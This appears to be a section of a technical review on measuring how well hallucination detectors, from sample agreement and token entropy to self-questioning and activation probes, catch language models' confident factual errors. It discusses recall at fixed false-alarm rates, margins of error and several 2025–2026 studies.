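A researcher can check all of a few hundred confident errors by hand, but with thousands it makes sense to concentrate on the answers over which two graders disagree, as long as the estimate corrects for oversampling them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) uses this approach on 300 claims that a medical question-answering system had accepted. Experts checked all 11 claims that a second grader disputed and 89 of the other 289. If they had found six mistakes, all among the disputed claims,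 pooling the 100 checks would give an error rate of 6%. Weighting each group by its true size, as the study does, would give six in 300, or 2%. The study estimates that simple pooling would have overstated its error rate about threefold.

In the cardiology study, experts confirmed 59 hallucinations, but they reviewed only questions the system had flagged at some point. Their list therefore leaves out any error the system never flagged, so recall on those 59 may be much higher than recall on all errors. To measure recovery, researchers have to grade the confident subset, or a random sample of it, without looking at what the detector flagged.

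### Drawing correct answers from the same subset

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires correct answers that pass the same confidence test as the errors. Tan and colleagues paired their confident errors with an equal number of correct answers, which may have included unconfident ones. Semantic entropy scored below 0.5 in six of their eight comparisons on confident errors, and as low as 0.36. Taken literally, a score of 0.36 means the detector usually rates the correct answer as more likely to be wrong than the error.

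The selection alone can produce this result. AUROC counts a tie as half a win for the detector. Confident errors have an entropy of zero because the researchers chose them for agreement. Let u be the share of correct answers on which the samples disagree at least once. An error then ties with a share 1 − u of the correct answers and loses to the rest, so

AUROC = (1 − u)/2

In the invented example, 1,600 of the 7,000 correct answers are unconfident, so u is 0.23 and the AUROC is 0.39. If all the correct answers came from the confident subset, every comparison would be a tie and the AUROC would be 0.5. Real scores differ slightly from the formula's values because fresh samples sometimes disagree on an error that passed the first test.

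Unmatched correct answers can also make a detector look better than it is. A probe can learn to treat hesitation as a sign of a correct answer. If it detected hesitation perfectly but could not otherwise tell correct answers from errors, it would score (1 + u)/2, or 0.61 in the example. It would be useless in practice, where a confidence filter has already removed the hesitant answers.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by applying their probability rule to both groups. For each of two tuned models, they compare 500 confident errors with 500 confident correct answers. Agreement between samples scores 0.54 and 0.52, just above chance. The groups still differ in confidence, because errors tend to lie nearer the threshold. Comparing errors and correct answers within narrow bands of probability would show whether a detector adds information beyond the confidence score.

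The confident errors and confident correct answers need to match on more than confidence. In Huang and colleagues' breakdown of tuned Mistral-7B by question set, 72% of the confident errors come from PopQA, but only 50% of the confident correct answers do. A detector that only recognised PopQA's style of question would have an AUROC of 0.61 on the two question sets combined. Scoring each question set separately removes this shortcut. Comparison with a length-only detector is another simple precaution, since a more complicated detector that cannot beat it on the confident subset has probably learned little about truth.

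### Recall and AUROC

A single score for all errors can hide a detector's failure on the confident ones. Suppose a detector catches 80% of 2,400 unconfident errors and 25% of 600 confident ones. It catches 2,070 of the 3,000 errors, or 69%. AUROC also averages over the two groups, weighted by the number of errors in each. If the detector's AUROC is 0.95 on the unconfident errors and 0.50 on the confident ones, both measured against the same correct answers, its overall AUROC is 0.86.

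Most papers report AUROC even when they do separate the confident errors. It summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag half of the correct answers, and a reader usually wants to know what happens at a low false-alarm rate. A rough conversion is possible if the detector's scores for wrong and correct answers follow two normal curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

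AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

recovery = Φ(d − z)

where z depends on the false-alarm rate and is 1.88 at 3%. An AUROC of 0.80 gives d = 1.19, and Φ(1.19 − 1.88) is 24%. The table applies the conversion to the invented subset, where a 3% false-alarm rate always means 162 false alarms.

| AUROC | Recovery at 3% false alarms | Errors caught, of 600 | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 18 | 10% |
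| 0.54 | 4% | 25 | 13% |
| 0.73 | 16% | 93 | 36% |
| 0.80 | 24% | 147 | 48% |
| 0.87 | 39% | 232 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 67% | 403 | 71% |

Here, a detector with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.80 misses three quarters of the confident errors. A detector with a recovery of exactly 25% catches 150 errors and raises 162 false alarms, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

Huang and colleagues' results provide a partial check of the normal curves. One of their detectors, which uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, has an AUROC of 0.69 on one model and 0.73 on another. When its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the errors, it flags 85% and 76% of correct answers, close to the 83% and 78% that the normal curves predict. However, this threshold flags most answers, far from the 3% in the table.

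The conversion can fail badly for detectors that give an all-or-nothing signal. For example, an evidence check might find a clear contradiction for a quarter of the confident errors and rank all other answers at random. Its AUROC would be only 0.625, from which the normal curves would predict 8% recall at a 3% false alarm rate, but its actual recall would be 27%. Because two detectors with the same AUROC can differ threefold in recall, researchers can avoid this problem only by reporting recall directly.

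Some detectors cannot operate at a false-alarm rate of exactly 3%. A score based on five samples takes only a few values, so moving the threshold by one step may raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 8%. In that case it is best to report recovery at both thresholds, with the false-alarm rate at each. Calculating precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, also requires the true ratio of wrong to correct answers. The detector with 25% recovery has a precision of 48% at the invented ratio of one wrong answer to nine correct ones, but 89% on a test set with equal numbers of each.

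Reporting both AUROC and a point on the curve also lets readers catch mistakes. Huang and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.54 and a false-alarm rate of 8% at 95% recall for agreement between samples on tuned Mistral-7B. These figures can't both be right, because a detector that catches 95% of errors at 8% false alarms has an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.92, or 0.87. Another of their tables repeats the 0.54, so the 8% is probably wrong.

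### Retention, net gain and the CM-Score

Before comparing methods, Huang and colleagues require each one to leave at least 97% of the confident correct answers correct. They call this share retention. The requirement applies to detectors and to remedies such as a prompt that asks the model to reply "I do not know" when unsure. An error counts as eliminated if the model abstains, hedges or gives the right answer. If a system withholds the answers a detector flags, 97% retention is the same as a 3% false-alarm rate, and the share of errors eliminated is the recovery.

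Any such comparison should include a control run. When Huang and colleagues applied no remedy, 3.7% of tuned Mistral-7B's confident errors still counted as eliminated. The prompt that invites the model to admit ignorance eliminated 7.8%, so nearly half of its apparent effect may not be due to the prompt.

Huang and colleagues also report a net gain, which is the number of confident errors eliminated minus the number of confident correct answers lost. This number depends heavily on the ratio of right to wrong answers. They calculated it on sets with equal numbers of each, but confident answers are mostly right. For tuned Qwen3-8B, on 600 right and 600 wrong answers, the prompt eliminated 74.8% of the errors and kept 65.2% of the correct answers, for a net gain of 240. At the same rates, the prompt would eliminate about 1,320 of the 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison and lose about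 1,790 of the 5,140 confident correct answers, for a net loss of about 470.

The 97% rule excludes that case, but meeting the rule does not guarantee a benefit. For tuned Mistral-7B, the prompt retained 97.2% of correct answers and had a net gain of 30 on the balanced set. At the model's real ratio of about three correct answers to one error, the prompt would remove slightly more correct answers than errors.

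Net gain is positive only if recovery divided by the false-alarm rate exceeds the number of correct answers per error. In the invented subset that number is nine, so a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate needs a recovery above 27%. Base Llama-3.1-8B has 37 confident correct answers for every confident error. A 3% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 42 of its correct answers, more than its 38 confident errors, so even 100% recovery would leave a net loss.

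Net gain gives equal weight to a withheld correct answer and an undetected error. That may suit a trivia app, but a medical service might accept ten needless referrals to a doctor to stop one false answer. Publishing the recovery and the false-alarm rate separately lets each user apply their own weights.

The CM-Score of Simhi and colleagues measures something close to recovery. CM stands for certainty misalignment, their name for a confident error on a question the model can answer. The score is

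CM-Score = |M ∩ C| / |C|

where C is the set of these errors and M is the set of errors that a method fixes or stops. The standard version takes C to be their strict group of errors, which are confident on all three measures, and a more flexible version takes the broad group. If a method stops 30 of 60 errors in the broad set but only 2 of the 20 in the strict set, it scores 0.50 on the flexible version and 0.10 on the standard one.

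On Natural Questions, averaged over six models, certainty-based methods did well on ordinary accuracy but much worse on the CM-Score, and prompt-based methods had the lowest CM-Scores. The score is useful for showing that an average can mislead, but it doesn't penalize false alarms, so a method that refused every question would score a perfect 1. Simhi and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly. That figure covers all correct answers, whether confident or not, so it is not the false-alarm rate on the confident subset.

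### Margins of error

Confident errors are often scarce, which limits the precision of measured recovery. For a recovery R on n errors, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n). At a measured recovery of 25%, the margin is 3.5 percentage points on 600 errors, 9 points on the 97 errors that base Mistral-7B made, and 14 points on base Llama-3.1-8B's 38 errors. With a 14-point margin, the true recovery could be anywhere from about 11% to 39%.

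The number of correct answers matters too, because they determine where the 3% threshold falls. With 500 correct answers, a measured false-alarm rate of 3% has a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.80, recovery under the normal curves is 16% at a false-alarm rate of 1.5% and 31% at 4.5%. With 5,400 correct answers, the range narrows to 22% to 27%. Chance features of the sample can also make a threshold look better than it is, so it helps to choose the threshold on one half of the data and measure recovery on the other, as Huang and colleagues do for their entropy threshold.

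For AUROC, researchers usually estimate the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test data with replacement and recalculating the score each time. The margin depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, whether that is the correct or the incorrect answers. Mittal and Mittal asked each of two models 200 TriviaQA questions, but one answered only 12 correctly and the other only 5. For the first model, the 95% interval for semantic entropy ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.86, which is good. They report that detector rankings nearly reversed between the two models, but with intervals this wide, the reversal could easily be due to chance.

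These margins leave out grading mistakes and differences between graders. The largest standard deviation in AUROC that Ielanskyi and colleagues found from the choice of grader alone was 0.04. A shift of that size would move a score of 0.80 to 0.76 or 0.84. If scores follow the normal curves, the detector would then catch 19% or 32% of errors at a 3% false alarm rate.

Comparing two detectors on the same errors is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. Suppose one detector catches 150 of 600 errors and another catches 170. If they were tested on different errors, the difference of 3.3 percentage points would have a margin of 5 points and could be due to chance. But if both were tested on the same errors and 140 of their catches were shared, then the first caught 10 that the second missed, and the second caught 30 that the first missed. The detectors differ on only those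 40 errors, so the margin shrinks to 2 points. Studies should therefore publish each detector's result for every answer, not only the totals.

Researchers can also use the margin to work out how many questions to ask. Measuring a recovery of 25% to within 5 points takes about 290 confident errors. Tuned Llama-3.1-8B made 596 on 22,267 questions, so about 11,000 questions would be enough. With the base model, researchers would need about 170,000. For models that rarely make confident errors, a looser confidence threshold may be the only practical way to get enough of them, but researchers would then be measuring recovery on less confident errors.

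## What sampling, token probability and self-questioning catch

Detectors that use only a model's output can look useful when scored on all answers but be much less useful on confident ones. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested the tuned Mistral-7B on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, and scored each answer by how many of ten samples agreed with it. The AUROC was 0.78 on PopQA and 0.72 on TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues used a similar detector on the same model and question sets, but only on answers with a mean token probability of at least 0.95. The AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing.

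Tan and colleagues compared three detectors this way. For each pairing of four models with two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA, they built one test set with confident errors and another with the same number of inconsistent errors. The table gives the range and mean of the eight AUROC scores.

| Detector | Confident errors | Mean | Inconsistent errors | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.46 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.88 |
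| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.56 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.66 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.79 |

On average, semantic entropy is the best of the three detectors at catching inconsistent errors and the worst at catching confident ones. Someone who chose a detector by its overall score would probably still choose semantic entropy.

The correct answers in these test sets may include hesitant ones, so token probability and P(True) may score somewhat higher on confident answers alone. Semantic entropy's score would rise only to about 0.5.

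### Disagreement between samples

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary more, but it only slightly improved the detection of confident errors in a test by Huang and colleagues, who chose the errors by token probability. For tuned Mistral-7B, the AUROC of sampling agreement was 0.51 at a temperature of 0.2, 0.54 at 0.7 and 0.55 at 1.0. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.53 over the same range.

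The gain is small even though more than half of Mistral's errors no longer repeated in every sample at a temperature of 1.0. The likely reason is that correct answers vary nearly as much. For a detector that gives only a yes or a no,

AUROC = (1 + recovery − false-alarm rate)/2

If a single differing sample counts as a flag, recovery at a temperature of 1.0 is about 56%, and an AUROC of 0.55 implies a false-alarm rate of about 46%. At a temperature of 0.7, the same calculation gives a recovery of about 32% and a false-alarm rate of about 25%. These estimates are rough because the actual detector also uses how many samples differ, but they show that false alarms rise along with recovery, so more disagreement does not mean better detection.

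The same caution applies to *OSCAR* (2026), which studied LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Several runs of the model agreed completely on 15.5% of its errors on TriviaQA, 20.0% on HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts) and 9.0% on RAGTruth (where the model works from supplied documents). *OSCAR* classes the remaining errors as detectable, but their share is an upper limit on what disagreement could catch, since some correct answers also differ between runs.

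Ganesh and colleagues tested more directly whether detectors respond to truth or to stability. They took four scores based on uncertainty, including one that compares samples, and averaged each separately over the right and wrong answers of sixteen models. They did the same for answers that persisted across versions of the prompt and answers that changed. The averages differed significantly between persistent and changing answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and question set, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. On TruthfulQA, where most errors persist, none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers. These results suggest that the scores mainly track stability, although Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide some ability to tell individual right answers from wrong ones.

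One set of results, from *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, seems to contradict this. Liew and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on answers that had passed a filter for agreement, and semantic entropy still scored between 0.58 and 0.71. The discrete version reached 0.76 on one question set. Every score would have been exactly 0.5 if the samples behind these scores had all been unanimous.

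The filter explains much of the difference. Liew and colleagues drew five samples at a temperature of 1.0 and kept answers with "high semantic consistency", which is looser than requiring sixteen samples to have the same meaning. Suppose the filter accepts four matches out of five. An answer that the model gives with probability 0.8 would pass 74% of the time, but five new samples would include at least one different answer 67% of the time. If the errors that pass are less stable than the correct answers that pass, semantic entropy can still distinguish some of those errors from correct answers, but its score then applies to fairly confident errors rather than errors the model repeats every time.

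Grading may also contribute. Liew and colleagues labelled these answers with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. On all of Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, semantic entropy scored 0.48 with those labels and 0.75 with labels based on word overlap. That difference is larger than any change the confidence filter made to semantic entropy's score, across all the models and question sets they tested. The filter raised the score in two of six cases, which would be odd if the labels were sound and the filter had removed most of the signal.

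### Token probability and entropy

Token probability still helps distinguish wrong answers from correct ones when all of them were selected for high probability. Within Huang and colleagues' confident subset, mean token probability had an AUROC of 0.66 for tuned Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. These scores are higher than Tan and colleagues' for the same kind of detector, probably because Huang and colleagues also required the correct answers to be confident. That requirement excludes hesitant correct answers, which would distort the comparison, so an answer with a mean of 0.96 is slightly more suspect than an answer with a mean of 0.999.

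Their best detector was the entropy of the model's final next-token probabilities, at 0.69 and 0.73. Unlike token probability, entropy also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over other tokens. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.95. If one other token has the remaining 0.05, the entropy is 0.20. If fifty tokens share it equally, the entropy is 0.39. Token probability is 0.95 in both cases. But entropy improves on token probability by only 0.03 for Mistral and 0.01 for Qwen, so the probabilities of the chosen tokens already capture most of what entropy detects.

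Huang and colleagues also measured how accuracy improves when a system withholds the confident answers with the highest entropy. Their figures can be used to calculate recovery, the share of confident errors caught. Tuned Mistral-7B gave 5,537 confident answers, of which 74.6% were right and about 1,406 were wrong. After the system withheld a fifth of them, 77.7% of the remaining 4,430 were right, which leaves about 988 errors. The threshold therefore caught 418 errors, or 30% of the total, but also withheld 689 correct answers, or 17% of those. The table shows the same calculation for the other results.

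| Model | Confident answers withheld | Recovery | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 30% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 42% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 37% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 51% | 22% |

Withholding answers at random would give a recovery of 20% or 30%, so entropy helps. But clearly more than half of the withheld answers are correct in every row except the first for Qwen, where the numbers of correct and incorrect answers are nearly equal.

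How much signal remains depends partly on how developers train the model. Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer over another, and the standard method keeps widening the gap between the two. Huang and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B with the standard method and another with a cap on that gap, then tested detectors on each copy's confident answers.

| Detector | AUROC, standard training | AUROC, capped training |
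|---|---|---|
| Agreement of five samples | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Mean token probability | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The cap reduced confident errors only slightly, from 1,641 to 1,580, so its larger benefit may be that the remaining errors are easier to detect. But the two copies do not make exactly the same confident errors, so part of the improvement in detection could come from a change in which answers pass the 0.95 threshold.

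### Asking the model about its answer

In Tan and colleagues' version of P(True), the model gets two options, A for true and B for false, and the score is the probability it assigns to "A". The prompt does not mention that the model wrote the answer.

On confident errors, P(True) beat token probability in six of eight comparisons. It scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on TriviaQA, but between 0.53 and 0.66 on SciQ, possibly because science errors more often involve confused concepts. A model that mixes up new and full moons when it answers may mix them up again when it checks its answer.

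P(True) has an advantage over sampling partly because it can vary even when all the samples agree. Entropy is the same for every unanimous set of samples, but P(True) can be 0.98 for one answer and 0.80 for another. This variation is useful only because P(True) tends to be lower for errors, which must have another explanation.

Sampling depends on the probability of an answer given the question, while P(True) depends on the probability of "true" given both the question and the answer. A wrong answer can dominate the samples because no other answer is likely. With "aluminium" already in the prompt, the model may draw on training text that compares aluminium with magnesium, even if that text has too little influence to change its first answer. This would help most with errors on questions the model can otherwise answer. If the model has learned the false claim that aluminium is the lightest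 structural metal, both methods should fail.

Another possible explanation is that P(True) picks up small differences in confidence that the agreement test missed. Token probability should pick up these differences too, but it scored lower, which suggests that they are not the whole explanation. An experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) could help settle the matter. GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers, ranging from plausible to absurd, for each of 1,929 TriviaQA questions. The researchers then asked it to verify each of these and its own answer, which they presented as someone else's. Applied to confident errors, this design would show whether a model accepts its own error more readily than an equally plausible one it would not have given. If so, the preference that produced the error also affects the check.

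Other results for self-questioning are mixed. Liew and colleagues used P(False), which reverses the self-questioning score. On their filtered answers, it scored between 0.50 and 0.68 and beat semantic entropy in only one of six comparisons. On unfiltered TruthfulQA answers from three models, it scored between 0.57 and 0.69, while semantic entropy scored between 0.42 and 0.55. Self-questioning therefore seems to have its clearest advantage where errors are most stable, which fits Tan and colleagues' results.

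Better scoring might help self-questioning. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.60, "no" has 0.05 and the rest goes to other words, the score is 0.92 instead of 0.60. This way, the score doesn't depend on how likely the model is to reply in the requested format. Across five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, it had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on TriviaQA. Those figures cover all errors, though, and the score may do worse on confident ones. Tan and colleagues' P(True) reached 0.80 to 0.85 on TriviaQA's inconsistent errors but dropped on the confident ones.

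Xie and colleagues also found that the scores cluster near zero and one, which they attribute to reinforcement learning. At a low false-alarm rate, the threshold therefore has to separate answers that nearly all score close to one. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct examples, including examples of self-evaluation, its average AUROC over seven tasks rose from 0.81 to 0.88. It is unknown whether the improvement extends to confident errors.

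Asking the model for a percentage instead is less promising. In Gabriel and Wang's tests over all errors, stated confidence from 0 to 100 had a mean AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for agreement in meaning and 0.82 for the entropy of the first answer token. Gabriel and Wang do not expect even first-token entropy to identify high-confidence falsehoods reliably.

P(True) still catches few errors. Under the normal curves used earlier, its mean AUROC of 0.66 corresponds to catching about 10% of errors at a 3% false-alarm rate, and its best AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to about 18%.

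### Recovery at a fixed cost

Huang and colleagues' comparison of five remedies comes closest to measuring recovery directly. In their summary, three remedies keep at least 97% of confident correct answers. Of these, a vote among ten samples removes 6.8% of confident errors, an entropy threshold removes 4.8%, and DoLa, which changes the model's output by contrasting its final layer with an earlier one, removes 8.3%. Of the other two, a prompt that encourages caution keeps 65.2% of correct answers, and asking the model to correct itself keeps 81.4%. Huang and colleagues write in the accompanying text that all five remedies meet the 97% requirement, but these two do not.

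The summary also gives the wrong model for the 65.2%. Its heading names Llama 3 8B, but the figure belongs to Qwen3-8B in the detailed results, which are more reliable. Each cell below gives the share of confident errors eliminated, followed by the share of confident correct answers kept.

| Remedy | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 3.7% / 99.8% | 0.5% / 100% | 3.2% / 99.7% | 0.5% / 98.8% |
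| Cautious prompt | 7.8% / 97.2% | 74.8% / 65.2% | 5.0% / 98.7% | 18.3% / 92.0% |
| Self-correction | 6.8% / 99.2% | 6.0% / 99.3% | 13.4% / 93.6% | 99.5% / 1.9% |
| Vote among five samples | 6.3% / 99.0% | 1.5% / 100% | 5.2% / 99.5% | 4.6% / 98.6% |
| DoLa | 6.2% / 99.5% | 5.7% / 80.5% | 3.4% / 99.0% | 2.2% / 98.3% |
| Entropy threshold, tuned | 8.3% / 97.7% | 7.7% / 98.3% | 7.4% / 98.7% | 4.8% / 99.0% |
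| Entropy threshold, untuned | 42.0% / 83.5% | 28.2% / 88.5% | 60.1% / 67.1% | 65.1% / 53.5% |

Only the vote and the tuned entropy threshold meet the 97% requirement on all four models. The vote withholds an answer if fewer than 60% of the samples agree, so an answer that three of five samples support still passes. This keeps false alarms low but catches few confident errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vote eliminated 5.2% of confident errors but withheld only 1.5%. The rest of the eliminated errors came out as correct or hedged answers, but so did 3.2% of confident errors with no remedy.

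The tuned entropy threshold recovers 5% to 8% of confident errors. Huang and colleagues tuned it on half of the data, which leaves about 300 errors per model for the test, or about 200 for Tülu. Mistral's 8.3% is about 25 errors, with a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. At the models' real ratios of right to wrong answers, this threshold would withhold slightly more errors than correct answers for Mistral and Qwen, but more correct answers than errors for Llama-3.1-8B, which gives more than eight confident correct answers for every confident error.

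On Qwen, the cautious prompt eliminated 74.8% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 34.8%. Under the normal curves, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77, better than entropy achieved on this model. But a prompt has no threshold that can be adjusted to reduce false alarms. If a graded score such as P(True) sorted the answers equally well, its recovery at a 3% false-alarm rate would be about 21%. The prompt's results on the other three models imply much weaker sorting, so Qwen may be an exception.

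Self-correction is even less predictable. Huang and colleagues show the model its previous answer, ask it to check the facts, and tell it to reply "I do not know" or give a correction if it finds any error or uncertainty. Mistral and Qwen kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Tülu 3 abandoned almost all of its answers, including 98.1% of the correct ones, so its 99.5% elimination rate is almost no evidence of an ability to recognise errors. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Delusions of Large Language Models* that self-reflection overturns high-confidence errors less easily than ordinary hallucinations.

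### Follow-up questions and stronger models

Some methods test an answer with questions about related facts instead of asking whether the answer is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cross-examination, in which one model questions another over several turns and looks for contradictions. In chain-of-verification, a model writes questions that check the claims in its draft, then answers those questions.

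Such questions could expose an error that the model repeats and justifies. A model that keeps answering aluminium might still give the density of aluminium as 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre and that of magnesium as 1.7, which contradicts its answer. The approach should work less well for isolated facts. If a model wrongly describes Masahito Noto as a baseball player, it may also invent a baseball team for him, and all its answers will agree. There appear to be no published figures for how many confident errors either method catches.

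Tan, Huang and Liew and their colleagues tested confident errors only in models of up to 14 billion parameters answering short factual questions. None of these was a leading model of 2026, and none reasoned at length before answering. When a model does reason at length, separate chains of reasoning may reach different conclusions and so reveal errors that short answers hide. But the probability of the final answer may become less informative, because by then the model is mostly repeating a conclusion it has already written.

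## What probes of internal activations catch

When every answer in a set is confident, a model's output contains little information that a detector can use to find the errors. The best results so far for output-only detectors correspond to catching about a fifth of confident errors at a 3% false-alarm rate. A probe has more data to use, because in models of 8 or 9 billion parameters each layer represents each token with about 4,000 numbers. Probes have generally scored higher than output-only detectors on the same confident errors, but how much higher depends on how researchers train and test them.

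### Training and testing a probe

The simplest probe is a weighted sum. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, computes

m = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled answers sets w and b so that m is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. Tan and colleagues use a small neural network instead, which can also respond to combinations of activations.

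They run the question and the model's answer through the model and record the activations of the last token at every layer. They then train a separate probe for each layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC on a validation set. If they chose the layer on the test data, a layer that did well there by luck would inflate the result. The choice of layer may not matter much, though. Wang fixed the layer in advance at two thirds of the model's depth, and for three models the AUROC was at most 0.013 lower than with the best layer.

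Information can leak between training and test data when related questions appear in both. Wang's questions are about company filings, often several per filing, and splitting them at random raised AUROC by up to 0.03 compared with keeping all the questions about a filing in the same set.

A probe can also learn quirks of the question set it was trained on, so Tan and colleagues tested each probe on new questions from that set and on questions from the other set. For example, a probe trained on SciQ's science questions was also tested on TriviaQA answers. The table gives the AUROC over four models and two test sets.

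| Errors | Same question set | Mean | Other question set | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.75–0.86 | 0.81 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.75 |
| Inconsistent | 0.86–0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89 |

On confident errors, P(True) averaged 0.66. The probes beat it in all eight comparisons on their own question set and in seven of eight on the other set. Assuming the normal curves used earlier, a mean of 0.81 corresponds to catching 26% of confident errors at a 3% false-alarm rate, and a mean of 0.75 to catching 18%.

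These figures may be too high for a general-purpose probe. Tan and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, so the probes in the top row were trained only on confident errors. This allowed a fair comparison of how hard each kind is to detect, but a developer would probably train one probe on all of a model's errors. About four fifths of those are inconsistent for models of this size, so the probe might mostly learn to detect uncertainty. Training on confident errors does seem to help, since Simhi and colleagues found that probes trained on them beat general-purpose mitigation methods by 1% to 5%.

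Another problem is that the correct answers may include hesitant ones, so some of the 0.81 could come from detecting hesitation instead of error.

### A general probe tested on confident answers

Wang's experiment avoids both problems. The probe trains on all of a model's answers, but the main test uses only confident ones, both right and wrong. An answer counts as confident if eight new samples all give the same number, to within 2%. The questions come from FinQA, in which a model must find figures in a company filing and use them to calculate something, such as a growth rate. The models reason step by step before answering, and the probe takes as input the average of their activations over everything they write.

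| Model | Confident answers that are wrong | Best output score, confident answers | Probe, confident answers | Probe, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The probe does only 0.02 to 0.06 worse on confident answers than on all answers. The best output score is whichever of P(True) and three measures of token probability did best. Unlike those scores, the probe learns from labelled answers, which could explain its lead. To test this, Wang trained classifiers on the four output scores with the same labels, and they reached only 0.54 to 0.65 on confident answers.

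Some of the probe's score doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and that probe scored 0.63, so it must have relied on surface features of the text. A fair baseline for the other probes is therefore about 0.63 instead of 0.5, although this check covered all answers to a pilot set of 800 questions, not just confident ones.

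Wang also reports how many confident errors a reviewer would find by checking the most suspicious answers first, which makes it possible to calculate recovery directly. For Qwen3-8B, the most suspicious 5% of confident answers contain 17% of the confident errors, and 79% of the answers in that group are wrong. Of every 100 confident answers, 23 are wrong, so the five most suspicious include about four errors and one of the 77 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. Checking 30% of the answers finds 60% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of about 21%.

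The normal curves predict that the probe would catch 12% and 59% of errors at those two false-alarm rates. They fit well except at the strictest threshold, where the probe catches more than predicted. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, they predict 20%, which is probably slightly low. Even at a false-alarm rate of 17%, the probe catches almost four errors for every correct answer it flags, so withholding the flagged answers would be a clear net gain.

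The comparison with P(True) changes if reviewers check a fifth of all answers, confident or not. The probe then finds 40% of Qwen's confident errors, 26% of Llama's and 33% of Gemma's, while P(True) finds 23%, 7% and 22%. Llama's 7% is worse than the 20% expected from picking answers at random, because P(True) mostly flags answers that the model was already unsure about.

The probe's advantage also depends on the type of error. Computation errors, in which the model finds the right figures but combines them wrongly, make up 38% to 53% of the confident errors. On these, the probe scores 0.70 to 0.74 and the classifier trained on output scores 0.50 to 0.56. The gap is smaller when the model leaves out a figure it needs, for example because it reads the wrong year. Refusals, such as a claim that the filing does not contain the figure, make up 4% to 11%. They are easy to detect, but removing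 them changes the probe's lead over the best output score by only about 0.01.

### Two results from the same study

Huang and colleagues also compared confident errors with confident correct answers, this time for short factual questions. They trained linear probes at four of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, on 2,000 answers of each kind. They used three versions of the model: one labelled "base", one after ten rounds of standard preference training, and one after ten rounds with the cap described earlier.

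| | "Base" | Standard training | Capped training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Layer 16 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Layer 24 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Layer 31 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Elsewhere in the paper, however, Huang and colleagues write that a model's internal representations give no early warning of a confident hallucination. They base this on a different method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In tuned Mistral-7B, the eventual answer becomes the top prediction and stays there from layer 28.4 on average for confident errors and layer 27.3 for confident correct answers. In Qwen3-8B, the average is layer 35.3 of 36 for both.

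The two results are compatible because the logit lens shows only which token is ahead at a layer and by how much, while a probe can use any pattern in the activations, including patterns that have no effect yet on the predicted token. For instance, a layer might contain a sign that the model barely recognises a person's name long before it contains a guess at that person's profession. The "no early warning" statement therefore holds, at most, for how the predicted token changes across layers. A detector based on the layer at which the answer takes the lead scores 0.61 for Mistral and 0.50 for Qwen, while a probe at layer 8, a quarter of the way through the network, scores about 0.74.

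The probes were trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, not to find the missing name, so they cannot support the claim that the model does not retain the correct answer internally, though Huang and colleagues also cite them as evidence for it.

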